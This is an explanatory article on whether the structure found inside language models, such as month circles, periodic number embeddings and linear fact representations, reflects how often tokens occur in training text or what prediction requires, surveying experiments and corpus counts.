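# Explaining what language models represent: training-data frequency or task demand

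## Two ways to explain what a language model represents

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Nobody designs its inner workings by hand, but researchers find orderly structure in trained models. For example, a model's representations of the twelve months lie around a circle in calendar order, and its representations of numbers vary in regular waves. A frequency explanation attributes such structure to how often words, or combinations of words, occur in the training text. A demand explanation attributes it to what the model has to compute to predict well. Both explanations can fit the same structure, so telling them apart takes some work, and researchers have done most of that work on numbers.

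### From text to vectors

Before a model processes any text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the integers from 0 to 999 because the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models has a single token for each of them. A longer number takes two or more tokens, which makes its representation harder to identify.

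Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, or vector, typically with hundreds or thousands of entries. This vector is the token's embedding, and its entries can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. The embedding passes through a stack of hidden layers, 48 of them in the older model GPT-2 XL, and each layer adds to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part, usually abbreviated MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. The vector passed between layers is called the hidden state. The term "representation" covers both embeddings and hidden states. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

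During training, the model predicts each next token in real text and is scored on its predictions. The score, or loss, at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. An optimizer then adjusts the embeddings and the weights in the layers to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over billions of tokens. The procedure has no built-in rule that March follows February or that 42 is even. If a trained model has a regular arrangement of months or numbers, that arrangement either helped lower the loss or was a side effect of something that did.

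To find out what a representation contains, researchers often use a linear probe. They collect embeddings labeled with a known property, such as the last digit of each number, fit a classifier that uses only weighted sums of the coordinates, and test it on held-out numbers. If the probe succeeds, the classes are separable, meaning that flat boundaries through the space can divide, for example, numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 7. This shows that a researcher can read the information from the embeddings, but it does not show that the model's later layers use it.

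### Months on a circle, numbers in waves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues first described the month circle in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B into many simple components, grouped components that point in similar directions, and looked at what each group encodes. In GPT-2, one group encoded the days of the week, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle.

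If January is month 1 and December month 12, the circle puts month $m$ at the coordinates

$$(\cos(2\pi m/12),\ \sin(2\pi m/12)).$$

The months sit in order around the circle, 30 degrees apart, with December next to January. This layout suits calendar sums because adding four months means turning by 120 degrees, and the end of the year needs no special rule. Engels and colleagues therefore tested the models on prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 right, Mistral 7B got 125, and GPT-2 got 10, slightly fewer than guessing among twelve months would yield. GPT-2 has the circle too, so the ability to do these sums cannot explain why the circle formed in that model, though some other demand of prediction might.

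"Circle" is a slightly loose term here. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the matching circle of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. They found seven separate states, in the right order around a ring, with little meaning in the positions between them. Mentioning a clock time along with the day moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.

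The structure in numbers is harder to see, because it is spread over many dimensions, and it takes a Fourier transform to bring it out. The idea is to ask how much of each regular wave a list contains. Take the eight values 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1. To test for a wave that repeats every two places, multiply the entries by +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, and add them up:

3 − 1 + 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 8.

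For a wave that repeats every four places, the multipliers are +1, 0, −1, 0, and the sum is 3 − 3 + 3 − 3 = 0. Apart from the constant average, every other wave that fits the list also gives zero. A plot of the results has one peak, a Fourier spike at period 2.

A second list is closer to the real case. It has a value for each number from 0 to 19, which is 5 for 0 and 10 and 1 for the rest. Only the multiples of ten stand out, but the plot has equal peaks at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, because building a sharp bump every ten places takes all the waves that repeat a whole number of times within ten places. The peak at period 2 appears even though 14 and 15 have the same value.

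For a language model, the list consists of embeddings. Fu and colleagues write the transform, for a wave of period $T$, as

$$F_{1/T} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i n/T},$$

where $x_n$ is the embedding of the number $n$ and $N$ is 1,000. The formula runs the multiply-and-add test on every coordinate at once, with a sine and a cosine wave together so that it does not matter where the wave starts. Squaring the results and adding them over the coordinates gives the power at that period, and a spike is a visible peak in power compared with neighbouring frequencies.

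Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, first reported such spikes in the number embeddings of a pretrained model, at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families all share the same 63 strongest frequencies. Other tokens common to the models showed no such agreement. Different companies built these models, so something the models have in common must account for the match. Two things they share are their training on human text and the task of predicting it.

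### What counting finds in ordinary text

The frequencies of words in text are extremely uneven, and they are uneven in a regular way. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency $f$ is roughly inversely proportional to its rank $r$ in the frequency list:

$$f = C/r,$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the text. Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, credit the discovery to Estoup, with the linguist George Kingsley Zipf as its popularizer, and give the more general form $f = C/r^{\alpha}$, in which the exponent $\alpha$ is usually close to 1. The top three words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, show both the pattern and its looseness:

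| Rank | Word | Occurrences | Predicted by C/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 69,971 | 69,971 |
| 2 | of | 36,411 | 34,986 |
| 3 | and | 28,852 | 23,324 |

Zipf's law is an approximation. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 books from Project Gutenberg, and one version passed a strict test on just over 40% of them. Researchers still disagree about why text follows the law at all. Zipf proposed a compromise of effort between speakers, who would like a few all-purpose words, and hearers, who would like a precise word for everything. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, derives the pattern in a computer simulation from two facts of language. Word classes differ greatly in size (English has few articles and very many nouns), and within a class a word has to be specific enough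 to pick something out but general enough to use again. The simulation produced the law only when both facts were included.

Numbers have a law of their own. By Benford's law, the leading digit $d$ occurs with probability

$$P(d) = \log_{10}(1 + 1/d).$$

| Leading digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (%) | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

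The formula follows if quantities are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, on which the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. On this scale, the distance from 1 to 2 is 30% of the distance from 1 to 10, and the distance from 9 to 10 is less than 5%. Populations, prices and river lengths range over many orders of magnitude and are spread roughly this way, but adult heights are not. Text mixes numbers from many kinds of sources, and the pooled numbers can follow the law even when those from the separate sources do not.

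Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, counted digits in a 22.4-terabyte corpus used to train the open OLMo models and found that they closely follow Benford's law. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contain every digit equally often. The models produced too many small digits. With Mistral 7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the output instead of 10%, and in wrong answers, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small. The models' answers are skewed in the same direction as the corpus, though this bias in output is so far only weak evidence about their internal geometry.

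Neither law explains a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. A smooth decline in frequency from small numbers to large ones can satisfy Benford's law. The repeating pattern comes from round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers occur more often than other numbers of similar size, in addition to the general preference for small ones. Part of the reason is that people round numbers, for example by reporting 99 people at a lecture as "100". They round this way because they use the decimal system, which probably goes back to counting on fingers. Custom also contributes, since manufacturers sell things in packs of ten and people celebrate the 25th and 50th anniversary rather than the 18th.

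### Three grades of statistic

"Frequency" can mean several things, and a frequency explanation is only as clear as the count it appeals to.

The simplest count is unigram frequency, how often a single token occurs regardless of its surroundings. Zipf's law and the finding that 50 occurs more often than 47 are both about unigram frequency. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) describes how grammatical and semantic groupings appear early in a model's embeddings, while word frequency continues to shape their geometry throughout training.

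Next comes co-occurrence, how often two tokens appear near each other. Raw counts mislead here, because two common words will often meet by accident, so one divides by what chance would give. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, write $P_i$ for the unigram probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ for the probability of finding $i$ and $j$ in the same window of text. The standard measure, pointwise mutual information, is

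$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

Suppose "March" and "April" each make up one token in 10,000. By chance, they would appear together in one pair out of 100 million. If they appear together fifty times as often as that, the measure is log 50, or about 3.9. Older word-embedding methods such as word2vec arrange the months in a circle even though they learn from co-occurrence alone. Karkada and colleagues derive this shape from the co-occurrence counts.

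The remaining grade covers everything involving more tokens or longer distances. After "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:" the next token should be 108. A table of token pairs can't supply that answer, because it depends on both numbers together. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones, so a model builds whatever it computes about whole sentences on top of simpler counts.

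The two kinds of explanation start to overlap when frequency explanations appeal to longer combinations of tokens. Strictly speaking, 108 following "15 and 93" is a fact about the frequency of such a combination. But no corpus contains every sum often enough to memorize, and the practical way to match the statistics is to add. The frequency explanations worth arguing about are therefore mostly those that appeal to single tokens or pairs.

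### The question in the case of numbers

The number spikes may come from frequency. Round numbers are common in text, and 40 and 70 appear in similar contexts ("about 40 people", "nearly 70 miles"). Training would then give their embeddings a shared feature that 43 and 71 lack. A feature that repeats every ten numbers produces peaks at 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, as in the list of twenty values above. Fu and colleagues favour this account of the spikes themselves on the project page for *Convergent Evolution*, because the spikes appear even in the raw counts of number tokens.

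The other account is that periods 2, 5 and 10 are there because they divide addition into easy parts. Short waves give the parity and last digit of the answer, and long waves give its rough size. Zhou and colleagues followed the sum of 15 and 93 through GPT-2 XL after further training on addition problems. Some components raised the scores of all numbers near the answer, which corresponds to a very long wave. Others contributed short waves. A wave of period 2 peaks at every even number, and the sum of two odd numbers is even. A wave of period 10 can peak at 98, 108 and 118, which have the right last digit. Each wave raises the scores of many numbers, but the waves reinforce one another only at 108, and the five strongest were enough to single it out.

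Both accounts can be true of the same model. The spikes were in GPT-2 XL's embeddings before its training on addition began, so Zhou and colleagues' observations show that a model can use the waves, but not why they formed. The waves could have formed as a by-product of round numbers and only later been used for addition. However, ordinary text contains prices, dates and scores, and a little arithmetic may help a model predict these from the start of its training. An explanation of the spikes also need not explain separability, because Fu and colleagues prove that a spike of any size can occur even when a probe cannot read the last digit.

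Someone who wants to change a model by changing its training data needs to know which explanation is correct. If a structure in the model reflects how often things occur in the data, changing those frequencies should change the structure. If the structure serves a computation, it is likely to form again from different text, as long as predicting that text requires the same computation.

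## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

An untrained language model has random weights, so in a loose sense any structure in a trained one comes from its data. We can test the claim once we specify the property to be explained, the count in the data or the computation thought to produce it, and what would happen to the property if that count or computation changed.

### Five things to explain

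A structure has several properties, and each may have its own cause. For the waves in number embeddings, they are:

| Property | Question about the numbers | How researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there a spike at period 10? | Fourier transform |
| Shape | Do numbers with the same last digit form a separate group? | Linear probe |
| Strength | How much of the variation among embeddings follows the wave? | Share of variance |
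| Timing | When in training does the spike appear? | Copies of the model saved during training |
| Use | Do the model's answers change if someone removes the wave? | Causal intervention |

A representation's existence and its shape can have different causes. Fu and colleagues trained a model on text in which they had replaced every number with a random draw from the corpus's numbers, so that 40 stayed common but no longer belonged to any particular context. The model still had the spikes, but a linear probe could not read the last digit. Frequency alone is therefore enough to produce spikes, but separable digits require something else. Timing would not have revealed this, because the spikes and the separability grew gradually together in ordinary training. A model can also have a representation without using it for a relevant task. For example, GPT-2 has a circle of months but fails at calendar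 sums.

### The objection from the loss

One might object that the contrast between frequency and demand is false, because frequency is part of the training loss. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so a feature is worth the share of tokens on which it helps, multiplied by what it saves on each. The loss is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A feature that saves 0.01 nats on one token in 10 is worth

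0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 nats per token,

and a feature that saves 2 nats on one token in 10,000 is worth

0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002 nats per token.

The common feature raises the probability of the right token by only 1% each time, while the rare one multiplies it by more than seven. The common one still reduces the total loss five times as much. On this view, every task demand includes a frequency, and frequency doesn't matter unless the feature reduces the loss, so there is no point in asking whether frequency or demand produced a structure.

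Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this product. They wanted to explain why the average loss falls smoothly, as a power law, when models grow, even though particular abilities often appear suddenly. They supposed that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they called quanta, such as the skill of continuing a numbered sequence. A well-trained model acquires the quanta in order of their usefulness for lowering the loss, and the frequencies with which text calls for them follow a power law, much as word frequencies do. Say that the $k$-th quantum helps on a fraction of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and that every quantum saves the same amount when it helps. After $n$ quanta, the loss still to be saved is proportional to

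$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

which is a smooth power law in $n$, although each quantum arrives all at once.

Ranking features by usefulness is the same as ranking them by frequency if they all save the same amount when they help, but otherwise the two rankings can differ. If the feature that saves 2 nats helped on one token in 1,000, it would save an average of 0.002 nats per token and rank first, despite being a hundred times rarer than the feature that saves 0.01 nats.

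Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial problem with 500 tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to say whether three particular bits in a string of 100 had an odd or even sum. Small networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models was weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicts well and grouped those that would push its weights in similar directions. On a logarithmic plot, the sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. They thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete, and they suggested that quanta might depend on one another.

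Later work gives more support to the idea that models learn in small steps than to the idea that frequency causes those steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stays on a plateau, drops over a short stretch of training and levels off again. The drops look alike, but many come early in training and fewer and fewer come later. This spread of learning times was enough to reconstruct the smooth decline in average loss. However, Wang and colleagues fitted one main drop to each token, whereas Michaud and colleagues had found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes.

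The power law itself is weak evidence about frequencies. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a randomly connected graph of about 8,000 points. The loss followed a power law even though neither the graph nor the walks contained one. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the law from text without any list of skills. They use the rate at which the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and the rate at which a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their formula has no free parameters, and on two datasets it matches the measured rate of improvement with more data.

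Frequency alone also does not determine when a skill appears. In the simplest version of the quantization model, a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the common optimizer Adam to train a network on two independent tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn. In a simplified mathematical model of the same setup, the rare task's learning time grew in proportion to its rarity under plain gradient descent, but levelled off at twice the common task's learning time under an optimizer that uses only the sign of each adjustment.

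A model may also need to learn some skills before it can learn others. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 small tasks through the training of nine models and found that the models learned them in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", mostly came after their components. But composites are probably also rarer in ordinary text than their components, so the order alone cannot show whether they came later because of dependence or frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) still lists frequency, composition and imbalance between tasks as competing explanations.

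### Varying the two causes separately

The effects of frequency and saving can be told apart even though, as the objection correctly says, the two multiply. A rectangle's area is its width times its height, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the area is due to the width, but we can still widen the rectangle without making it taller and measure how the area changes. Similarly, we can't say what share of this circle comes from frequency, but we can test whether the circle changes when the counts change and the task stays the same.

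The amount a computation saves in the loss is multiplied by how often that computation helps. Most frequency explanations instead appeal to how often tokens occur, citing Zipf's law or the preference for round numbers. The number 40 can be common in text that involves no addition, and an experimenter can make it rarer without changing how addition works.

This suggests a two-by-two design, here with the number waves as the example:

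| | Demand fixed | Demand changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts fixed** | Retrain from new random weights. Both explanations predict the same waves. | Keep the counts of numbers but change what the model must predict from them. Frequency predicts the same waves, demand predicts different ones. |
| **Counts changed** | Make round numbers no more common than their neighbours but leave the arithmetic alone. Frequency predicts that the spike at period 10 goes, demand predicts that it stays. | Train on text from a society that counts in twelves. Both explanations predict new waves. |

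Retraining a model from a different random start, with nothing else changed, shows how large a difference has to be before it is meaningful. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models received the answers and a code number for each city, but not the coordinates. Even on a single task, the internal representations differed substantially from one random start to another.

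Changing the task also had a clear effect. Training on distances arranged the cities in threads, training on angles spread them over a two-dimensional sheet, and training on compass directions left them in fragments. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates from most of the models, so the task affected the shape of the map more than whether there was one. When Park trained models on two or three tasks at once, their representations became more alike, even between models that had no task in common. Tasks that look different can evidently share a demand, and these presumably all required the positions of the cities.

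Park's experiment does not hold every count fixed, because a new task brings new answers and the answers are part of the text. Language models generally have this problem, since text is both their input and what they predict. Image classifiers do not. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, trained the same small network on the same pictures of simple shapes to output either the shape's size, its horizontal position or its vertical position, and then measured how sensitive the hidden representation was to each kind of change in the picture. The property that the network had to output accounted for practically all of the sensitivity when it was size, and for 72 or 73% when it was a position. The pictures were identical, so the difference must come from the task demand. An experimenter cannot isolate task demand as completely in a language model, but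 can, for example, keep the counts of single tokens fixed and change how the tokens combine.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) come close to varying frequency alone. They trained small networks to report four independent features of a string of bits. Two of the features were easy (the value of one bit) and two were hard (whether several bits had an odd sum). One feature of each type was present in half of the examples, and the other in a tenth. The networks learned to report all four perfectly, so they represented all of them, but the rarer features accounted for less of the variance in the last hidden layer.

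Part of this gap may come from the measure itself. A feature present in a fraction $p$ of examples contributes variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.09 when $p = 0.1$, even if the network keeps "present" and "absent" the same distance apart for both features. Task demand also differs somewhat. Guessing from the base rate alone gives a loss of 0.69 nats for the common feature and 0.33 for the rare one, so the network has less to gain from computing the rare one.

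Frequency seems to affect precision too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared the representations of common English words in different models and found closer agreement on more frequent words. The results suggest that noise is proportional to the inverse square root of frequency, as sampling error is, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times the noise. This is weaker evidence about causes because the study did not manipulate word frequency, and rare words differ from common ones in other ways.

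All of these findings about strength are consistent with the demand explanation. A structure's effect on the total loss depends on how often it is needed multiplied by how much it reduces the loss each time, so a rarer need should produce a weaker or later structure under this explanation too. A change in the kind of structure, such as waves of period 12 in place of period 10, would count against the demand explanation if only the token counts had changed.

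The remaining cell, in which both training-data frequency and task demand change, does little to separate the two explanations. People who counted in twelves would round to multiples of twelve and also carry at twelve, so either explanation would account for waves of period 12. Comparing two companies' models has the same weakness, because they are trained on different text for somewhat different purposes.

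### Is this word here, or what is the angle?

What a feature encodes also matters for explaining where its shape comes from. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) distinguishes presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is present, such as the word "January", from value-coding features, which represent a quantity, such as an angle or a coordinate. A linear readout can recover either kind of feature.

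Nothing about twelve yes-or-no detectors requires a circle. With enough dimensions, each month could have a direction at right angles to all the others. But models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so directions have to overlap, and the readout for one feature picks up some of the others. Take a simple network that compresses a list of words and then reconstructs it. Before a final correction, its readout for word $i$ is

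$$\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $w_j$ is the direction for that word. Suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" have an overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$ of 0.3. Whenever "December" is present, the readout for "Christmas" rises by 0.3. If the two words usually occur together, this is a cheap step towards the right answer. If they never do, it is an error that the network has to suppress. A network short of dimensions therefore does best when words that occur together overlap. January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the months end up in a circle, as Prieto and colleagues found with a network trained only on which words occur in passages of Wikipedia.

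The geometry of a value-coding feature comes from the quantity it encodes. If a linear readout can recover both the sine and the cosine of an angle, plotting one against the other gives a circle, whatever the statistics of the inputs. The network represents the quantity because the task involves calculating with it. Prieto and colleagues give this explanation for the circles in networks trained on modular addition and the maps in networks trained on directions between cities, where the inputs have no correlations to copy.

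One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether the inputs occur together in a pattern that matches the structure. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the task has to explain the shape. A match is less decisive, because a circle that came from co-occurrence also has a sine and a cosine that a probe can read. It therefore also meets the definition of value coding, and later layers may come to calculate with it. The months in Llama 3 8B could be such a case, since co-occurrence can account for their circle and the model is also nearly perfect at calendar arithmetic. Numbers are also open to both readings, since the embedding of 40 may mostly encode which token it is, or it may encode the last digit as an angle.

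### Causes that are neither frequency nor demand

Architecture, optimizer and tokenizer also shape representations, and none of them is a form of training-data frequency or task demand. Fu and colleagues found that an LSTM, an older kind of network, had the spikes but no separable digits after training on the same text as a transformer. They also found that the choice of optimizer changed how well a probe could read the digits. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds a limit on what each architecture can express to the quantization model, so a network may be unable to express a skill even if the skill is common and useful.

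The tokenizer is especially awkward because changing it changes both the token frequencies and the task demand, even though the text stays the same. If 108 is a single token, it has a unigram frequency, and the model has to produce it in one step. If the tokenizer splits it into digits, 108 no longer has a unigram frequency, and the model has to get three digits right in turn.

A complete claim must specify what stays fixed. An example for the number spikes is that, in a transformer with a given size, tokenizer and optimizer, the spike at period 10 exists because round numbers are more common than their neighbours, and that it will disappear if someone evens out these frequencies without changing the arithmetic the text requires.

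## Comparing corpus counts with internal structure

The easiest way to test a frequency explanation is to count how often the relevant words or numbers occur in the training text, measure the structure in a model that is already trained, and check whether the two rise and fall together. Researchers usually summarize the result as a correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no linear trend. A rank correlation is similar but compares only the order of the items. Exact counts require access to the training text, so much of this work uses models with public corpora, such as EleutherAI's GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models.

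An early comparison examined a model's answers rather than its internals. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted the integers in the Pile and asked GPT-J questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" With two worked examples in the prompt, multiplication accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of first numbers than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, which GPT-J mostly got right, the gap was 16.8 points. The model also did more than 20 points better when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23.

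Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim, and difficulty is one confounder. Small numbers and round numbers are common, and they are also easy to multiply. Multiplying 18 by 10 is easier than multiplying it by 83, however often someone has seen either number. The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers also vanished when the prompt contained eight examples and the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. However, accuracy was then 99.6%, which left almost no room for a gap.

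### Facts that a straight-line formula can recover

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared counts with structure inside the model. They studied facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. To complete "The capital of France is", a model takes the hidden state for "France" through many nonlinear layers and arrives at a final hidden state from which it predicts "Paris". For some relations, one simple formula does nearly the same job:

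$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

where $s$ is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer and $o$ is the final hidden state. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every country. This formula is a linear relational embedding. To estimate $W$, one takes eight examples of the relation, measures how small changes in $s$ affect $o$, and averages the results.

An obvious check is whether the formula predicts the same word as the model. But a formula that always gives one popular answer can pass this check if the model often gives that answer too. Merullo and colleagues therefore preferred a causal score. They ran the formula backwards to find the change in the subject's hidden state that should replace one object with another,

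$$\Delta s = W^{+}(o' - o),$$

where $W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$ and $o'$ belongs to the new object. They might edit the state for "Miles Davis", for example, so that the model names the guitar as his instrument instead of the trumpet. The score is the share of such edits that work.

The researchers started with 25 factual relations and dropped one because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They then searched about two trillion tokens of OLMo's training text for 10,488 subjects and objects, which took 900 processors about a day. They counted a subject and an object as co-occurring if both appeared in the same training sequence. They could then count what the model had seen by each of eight checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

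The causal score correlated at 0.82 with co-occurrence, 0.66 with subject frequency and 0.59 with object frequency. There also seemed to be a threshold above which the average score exceeded 0.9. Relations passed it when their subjects and objects had co-occurred, on average, at least 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and about 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good formulas, so the count appears to matter more than how long the model has trained.

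Models can recall facts without this structure. The names of stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B gave the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt contained five examples, while the causal score was only 44%. Co-occurrence therefore seems related to how a model stores a fact as well as to whether it can recall it. For eight commonsense relations the correlation was only 0.42, perhaps because co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often such knowledge appears in text. For example, text can explain what historians do without using the phrase "researching history".

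Merullo and colleagues could also roughly estimate how often an object occurs in the corpus from the quality of the linear formulas. They fitted a regression on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, where 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency, compared with 31% for guessing the average frequency. Individual estimates could be far off. The regression underestimated the frequency of "Princess Diana" by a factor of 4.6 when the subject was Prince William and by a factor of 207 when it was Prince Harry.

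How much weight can the correlation of 0.82 bear? If the 24 relations were independent data points, it would be compatible with true values from about 0.62 to 0.92, so its lead over the 0.66 for subjects could partly be luck. A newer check gives a different ranking. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, examined 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B:

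| What is counted | Merullo and colleagues | Rohweder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Subject | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The columns are not directly comparable. Rohweder and colleagues used rank correlations, counted whole documents and measured how often the formula agreed with the model. Agreement is easier when a relation has few possible answers. For example, when asked for a person's university, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, which a formula can reproduce without any information about them.

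Correlations across so few relations are also fragile. In two of the 28, the answer was a year, and the tokenizer put a separate space token in front of it. The formula and the model both predicted the space, so they appeared to agree perfectly. Rohweder and colleagues' main result was a correlation of 0.74 between the quality of the formula and how readily the model produces the answer after a neutral prompt such as "France is known for". If they had not noticed the space tokens, it would have been 0.42. This readiness predicted the formula's quality better than any corpus count did, although frequent co-occurrence may be the reason an answer comes readily.

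A comparison within one relation avoids some of these problems, because countries differ less from one another than from stars. Rohweder and colleagues examined 22 countries for which the model correctly named both the capital and the largest city. The formula recovered the capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 they had added, which appear less often in text. The samples are small, but the difference is in the same direction as the correlation with co-occurrence.

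Even a well-established correlation would not favour frequency over task demand here, because a more common pair also gives the model more chances to lower its loss. Counting the two orders separately might help. Merullo and colleagues also counted occurrences such as "Paris, France", where the model has to predict the country from the city. If the formula from country to capital exists because it helps prediction, occurrences with the country first should matter more.

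### Neurons that favour the digit 1

Shao and colleagues found that OLMo's corpus follows Benford's law and that models overproduce small digits. They also looked for the source of this bias inside the models. They used seven tasks: addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating a function, finding a root to the nearest integer, solving a linear equation, and continuing a sequence. Each task had more than 1,000 questions, and the answer key was balanced, so it could not cause a preference for 1.

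To see where the preference arises, they converted the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the ten digits. Small digits became more likely than the others only in the last layers. After layers where 1, 3 and 6 were equally likely, the probability of 1 rose fastest. In the late layers, the preference followed the MLP outputs much more closely than the attention outputs.

An MLP contains thousands of neurons, and each adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state in proportion to how active it is. Shao and colleagues converted these vectors into rankings of the vocabulary and scored how strongly each neuron favours each digit:

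$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\text{sum of the ranks of all ten digits}}{\text{rank of digit } i}.$$

A neuron has a high score for 1 if it ranks 1 near the top of the vocabulary and the other digits far down. The scores, combined over all neurons, had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the corpus. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only ten digits and almost any two series that decline from 1 to 9 correlate strongly. Even the series 9, 8, 7, ..., 1 has a correlation of 0.86 with the shares that Benford's law predicts.

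Pruning provides stronger evidence. Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, and only while the model was producing digits. In root problems, the share of 1s in Mistral 7B's output fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, but for Gemma 2 9B on linear equations it barely moved, from 11.04% to 10.98%. Pruning corrected some wrong answers but hardly improved overall accuracy. With Qwen2.5 7B, it corrected the answers to 5.05% of the linear equations, but accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so it must have made about 4.4% of the answers wrong that had been right.

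The drop in 1s is good evidence that these neurons help cause the bias. Pruning cannot show that the corpus counts produced the neurons, because it happens after training and would have the same effect however the neurons had formed. Products of random numbers, for example, tend to begin with small digits, so a model could acquire a preference for 1 by learning what products look like, even if 1 were no more common than 9 elsewhere in the text. Shao and colleagues call pruning "causal evidence" that the digit bias in the corpus can affect a model's behaviour, but in their limitations they make no causal claim about the corpus and leave controlled changes to training for future work.

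The frequency explanation is still plausible here. When the context doesn't determine the next digit, a model minimizes its loss by giving each digit a probability close to its frequency in similar text, and small digits are more common in most text. The bias toward small digits was strongest where the models made errors, as one would expect if they were falling back on these frequencies.

### A logarithmic number line

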